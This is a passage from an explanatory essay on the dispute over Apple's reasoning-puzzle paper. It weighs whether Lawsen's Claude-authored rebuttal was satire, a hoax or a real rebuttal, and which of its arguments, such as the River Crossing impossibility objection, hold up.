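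Pushkin and Abbé then had the models look eight moves ahead and vote whenever their answers disagreed. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved every Checker Jumping puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17. The 16-checker puzzle takes 288 moves, more than the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve. But the models needed a lot of outside organisation, and GPT-5.2 used over 40 million tokens per solution on the largest puzzle.

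Models working alone had more mixed results. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen Plus, all released in 2025, on nine puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 remained stable at the fourth level of difficulty in Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did. The team took the sharp drops as a sign of brittle, heuristic reasoning, but small errors that accumulate can also cause them.

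Models can carry out longer procedures when they have tools. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model works through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's fingerprint, in a chain of 196 dependent tool calls. A single wrong bit would spoil the result, so this is a demanding test of exact execution, though it differs from Apple's test.

AI has solved open problems in mathematics despite its trouble with long lists of moves. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a computer-checked version.

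## What Lawsen said afterwards: joke, hoax or rebuttal

Within a week of posting the comment, Lawsen published a Substack essay about it called "When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral". Lawsen's account of the episode is given here second-hand, from passages that The Decoder and Kellogg quoted.

The Decoder reports that Lawsen had Claude write the reply as a joke, and was surprised by how fast it spread and how many people took it seriously. Lawsen found the attention "kind of scary".

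In the passage Kellogg quotes, Lawsen explains what changed their mind about the joke. A researcher in the field told Lawsen about regularly having to review conference submissions of roughly the same quality as the paper. Lawsen had intended "obvious satire", but the result was apparently "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit", and Lawsen then realised they had "messed up".

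The mistake Lawsen describes there concerns how readers would react, not the paper's algebra. Lawsen seems to have assumed that any expert in the field would see through a paper like this, but the reviewer said that experts saw similar papers all the time.

The reviewer is unnamed and was giving a personal impression, but Lawrence Chan had said something similar about the Apple paper in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. He thought the paper was sloppy and overclaimed, though no more so than the average machine learning conference submission. He wrote that anyone who has reviewed for such a conference knows that the ladder of quality "goes all the way up and all the way down". If he and the reviewer are right, readers could not have recognised Lawsen's comment as a joke from its sloppiness, because it was not visibly worse than real bad papers.

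### What Lawsen kept and what they withdrew

In the quoted passages from the essay, Lawsen neither defends nor retracts any particular argument. According to The Decoder, he admitted that the comment was full of errors, but that does not identify which parts to discard. The comment's second version is much more specific. It states that its "high-level conclusion remains unchanged", but it changes much of the support for that conclusion.

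| Claim in the first version | What happened to it in the second |
|---|---|
| Apple's results mostly reflect the design of the experiments | Kept |
| River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution | Kept |
| The tokens needed for Tower of Hanoi grow with the square of the number of moves | Withdrawn and discussed in an appendix |
| Models fail at about eight disks because they reach the output limit | Replaced by the suggestion that models misjudge how much they can write |
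| River Crossing is NP-hard | Dropped |
| Blocks World belongs to PSPACE | Replaced by a narrower claim about finding the shortest solution |

The paper kept its conclusion after losing its main argument, the token formula, which is a reason for some suspicion. The conclusion may have had enough other support, or Lawsen may have believed it before having the argument, and each explanation seems partly right. The River Crossing objection didn't depend on the formula, and people on X were already complaining about output limits before Claude wrote the paper. But an impossible River Crossing puzzle doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results, and the second version offered very little evidence for its new explanation of those same scores.

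Lawsen does not necessarily stand by everything else that stayed in the paper. The wrong arXiv number for the Apple paper also stayed in, and presumably he would not defend it.

### Three kinds of paper

A satirist exaggerates something to mock it and wants readers to notice. A hoaxer wants to fool readers, at least for a while, usually to test whether an editor or expert can tell good work from bad. Someone writing a rebuttal wants readers to believe it. The same text could be any of these, depending mostly on what the author intended, and the main evidence of Lawsen's intent is Lawsen's own account.

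The first version contains some jokes, including its title. In the acknowledgements, Opus and Lawsen thank two AI models and everyone who spotted a mismatched bracket in an earlier draft. In the conclusion, they write that Apple's results show that "models cannot output more tokens than their context limits allow", and they list this among "valuable engineering insights". Read as satire, that is quite a good deadpan line, since nobody needs an experiment to learn that a model can't exceed its limit. RCR Wireless quoted the whole passage as the paper's conclusion and apparently took it seriously.

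It is hard to blame readers for missing these jokes, because the rest of the text is an ordinary short machine learning paper. Many did not know who "C. Opus" in the byline was. Those who did could not be sure the byline was a joke, because Lawsen maintained in the second version that Claude deserved to be first author.

If we believe Lawsen, the comment was meant as satire, and it failed because so many readers missed the joke. That doesn't make it a hoax, since Lawsen explained the joke within days and nothing in the quoted passages suggests a plan to trick anyone. Someone who had planned a trick would also have had good reason to boast about its success, but Lawsen said they had messed up. That account is less flattering and therefore somewhat more believable.

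Many readers used the first version as a rebuttal, whatever Lawsen intended. Despite the jokes that remain in its acknowledgements, the second version is a rebuttal, because it corrects the first version's arithmetic, answers criticism and argues for a conclusion.

### Marcus's comparison with Sokal

Marcus called the comment a "Sokal-hoax style joke". In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got the cultural studies journal *Social Text* to publish an article that argued physical reality is a social construct and was full of deliberate nonsense about physics. He then revealed the hoax in a magazine, saying he had wanted to see whether the editors would print nonsense that sounded good and suited their politics.

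The comparison is right in one respect, which is that in both cases people accepted a text that looked scholarly and reached a conclusion they liked, without checking it. This annoyed Marcus about the people reposting the comment, and he had a point.

Otherwise the two cases are not much alike. Sokal set out to deceive a particular group of editors, who read and printed his article. Lawsen posted his comment to a server that does not send papers out for peer review, so no editor vouched for the argument. Sokal wrote his nonsense on purpose, but Lawsen says the comment's worst error came from a human reader's suggestion, which sounds like an accident. Sokal was also pleased with the outcome, whereas Marcus himself says Lawsen acknowledged the joke "with chagrin".

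Another problem with treating the episode as a test of Apple's critics is that nobody recorded how many of them noticed the comment's mistakes, so they can't be compared with the number who reposted it credulously. Chan is an awkward case for Marcus. His post, written the day after the comment appeared, listed it among several pieces that had already pointed out problems with the Apple paper. He later added a footnote calling the comment "quite sloppy" and saying that he did not think all of its claims held up. Other readers wrote to Lawsen about the token formula. Most of these people were on the comment's side of the argument, or at least not on Apple's, but they still found the mistakes.

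### Calling it a joke and then correcting it

At first sight, Lawsen's behaviour in mid-June looks inconsistent, because a joke would not need a corrected edition. If the paper's conclusion was worth defending in one, calling the paper a joke looks like a convenient way to avoid blame for its errors. The editors of RCR Wireless hinted at this suspicion when they wrote that Lawsen's essay "explains the exercise away as a joke".

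The suspicion has some basis. The first version reports an experiment on four models, which a pure joke would not have needed. People had also begun to find errors by the time Lawsen gave the explanation, so its timing was convenient.

But Lawsen did not use the joke as an excuse to leave the paper's calculations uncorrected. He corrected them as well as publishing the essay, which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted to escape criticism. The odd title and the acknowledgement of o3 and Gemini were also there from the first day, before anyone had complained.

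On a fairly simple reading, Lawsen was sincere both times. The joke was in the form, a grand scientific reply to a famous paper, with an AI model as lead author defending the reasoning of AI models. Lawsen, like plenty of other people that week, thought the complaints in the reply were more or less right. Similarly, a columnist who mocks a policy by writing a fake government memo may believe every criticism in it. If thousands of readers took the memo for a real leak, the columnist would have to say that it was invented, and might well want to check its figures too, since people were now relying on them.

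This reading also explains a small difference in wording. The Decoder wrote that the comment "was never intended as a genuine rebuttal", while Lawsen's phrase, in the passage Kellogg quotes, is "obvious satire". Satire usually has a target and a point, so its author can mean some of what it says without intending a rebuttal.

Lawsen may have been less clear about all this on 10 June than the essay suggests. People often post things half in jest and decide how serious they were after seeing the reaction. The quoted passages can't rule that out, but the mixed reading fits the evidence better than either a pure joke or a pure excuse.

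### Whether the joke matters to the arguments

After Lawsen's explanation, readers disagreed about how much of the comment's argument survived. Marcus thought the matter closed and complained that people still treated the comment as "real and convincing". But a joke can contain a convincing argument even if its author did not mean it as a real rebuttal. Marcus also linked to a list of the comment's mathematical errors, but his post about the joke never mentions the comment's best objection, which concerned River Crossing.

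Kellogg called the comment a joke but still singled out that objection. Sukhareva, who thought the Apple paper held up well, called the rebuttal "somewhat of a joke" but answered it in detail because so many people were sharing it as a complete refutation. RCR Wireless wrote that the joke changed the story even though the arguments were the same.

Kellogg and Sukhareva had the better approach. A three-person boat can't take six pairs across the river, whether or not Lawsen was joking when he pointed this out. Chan made the same objection in earnest and cited a published proof. Apple later removed the impossible puzzles from its paper, which suggests it took the objection seriously.

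The joke does matter for claims that readers had to take on trust. Anyone can check the River Crossing claim with a pencil and could have checked the token formula, though few did. But for the results of the Lua test, readers have only Lawsen's word. Readers would normally assume that the tests went roughly as described, but it is reasonable to trust a paper less when its own author calls it a joke full of errors. This matters little here, because Chan also says that the leading models could write the program, but a more surprising result would have provided almost no evidence.

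Some readers did not learn for months that the comment was a joke. In November 2025 Hongsup Shin published a write-up of the Austin ML Journal Club's discussion of the Apple paper, under the same title as the paper, and presented the comment as serious work by researchers at Anthropic. Six days later Shin added a correction after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake. Shin apologised for not checking the source, but argued that the satire had worked "precisely because it articulated legitimate methodological concerns" that many researchers shared.

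Unlike Kellogg, Shin singles out the distinction between a model that cannot solve a puzzle and one that decides to stop. Shin adds that this cannot fully explain Apple's results, since models also failed when Apple gave them the method. That is a sensible verdict on an argument that Shin first read as a real paper and then had to reconsider as a joke. The post still says that River Crossing is NP-hard. Shin gives no source for this claim, but it appears in the first version of the comment, and Lawsen had dropped it in June.
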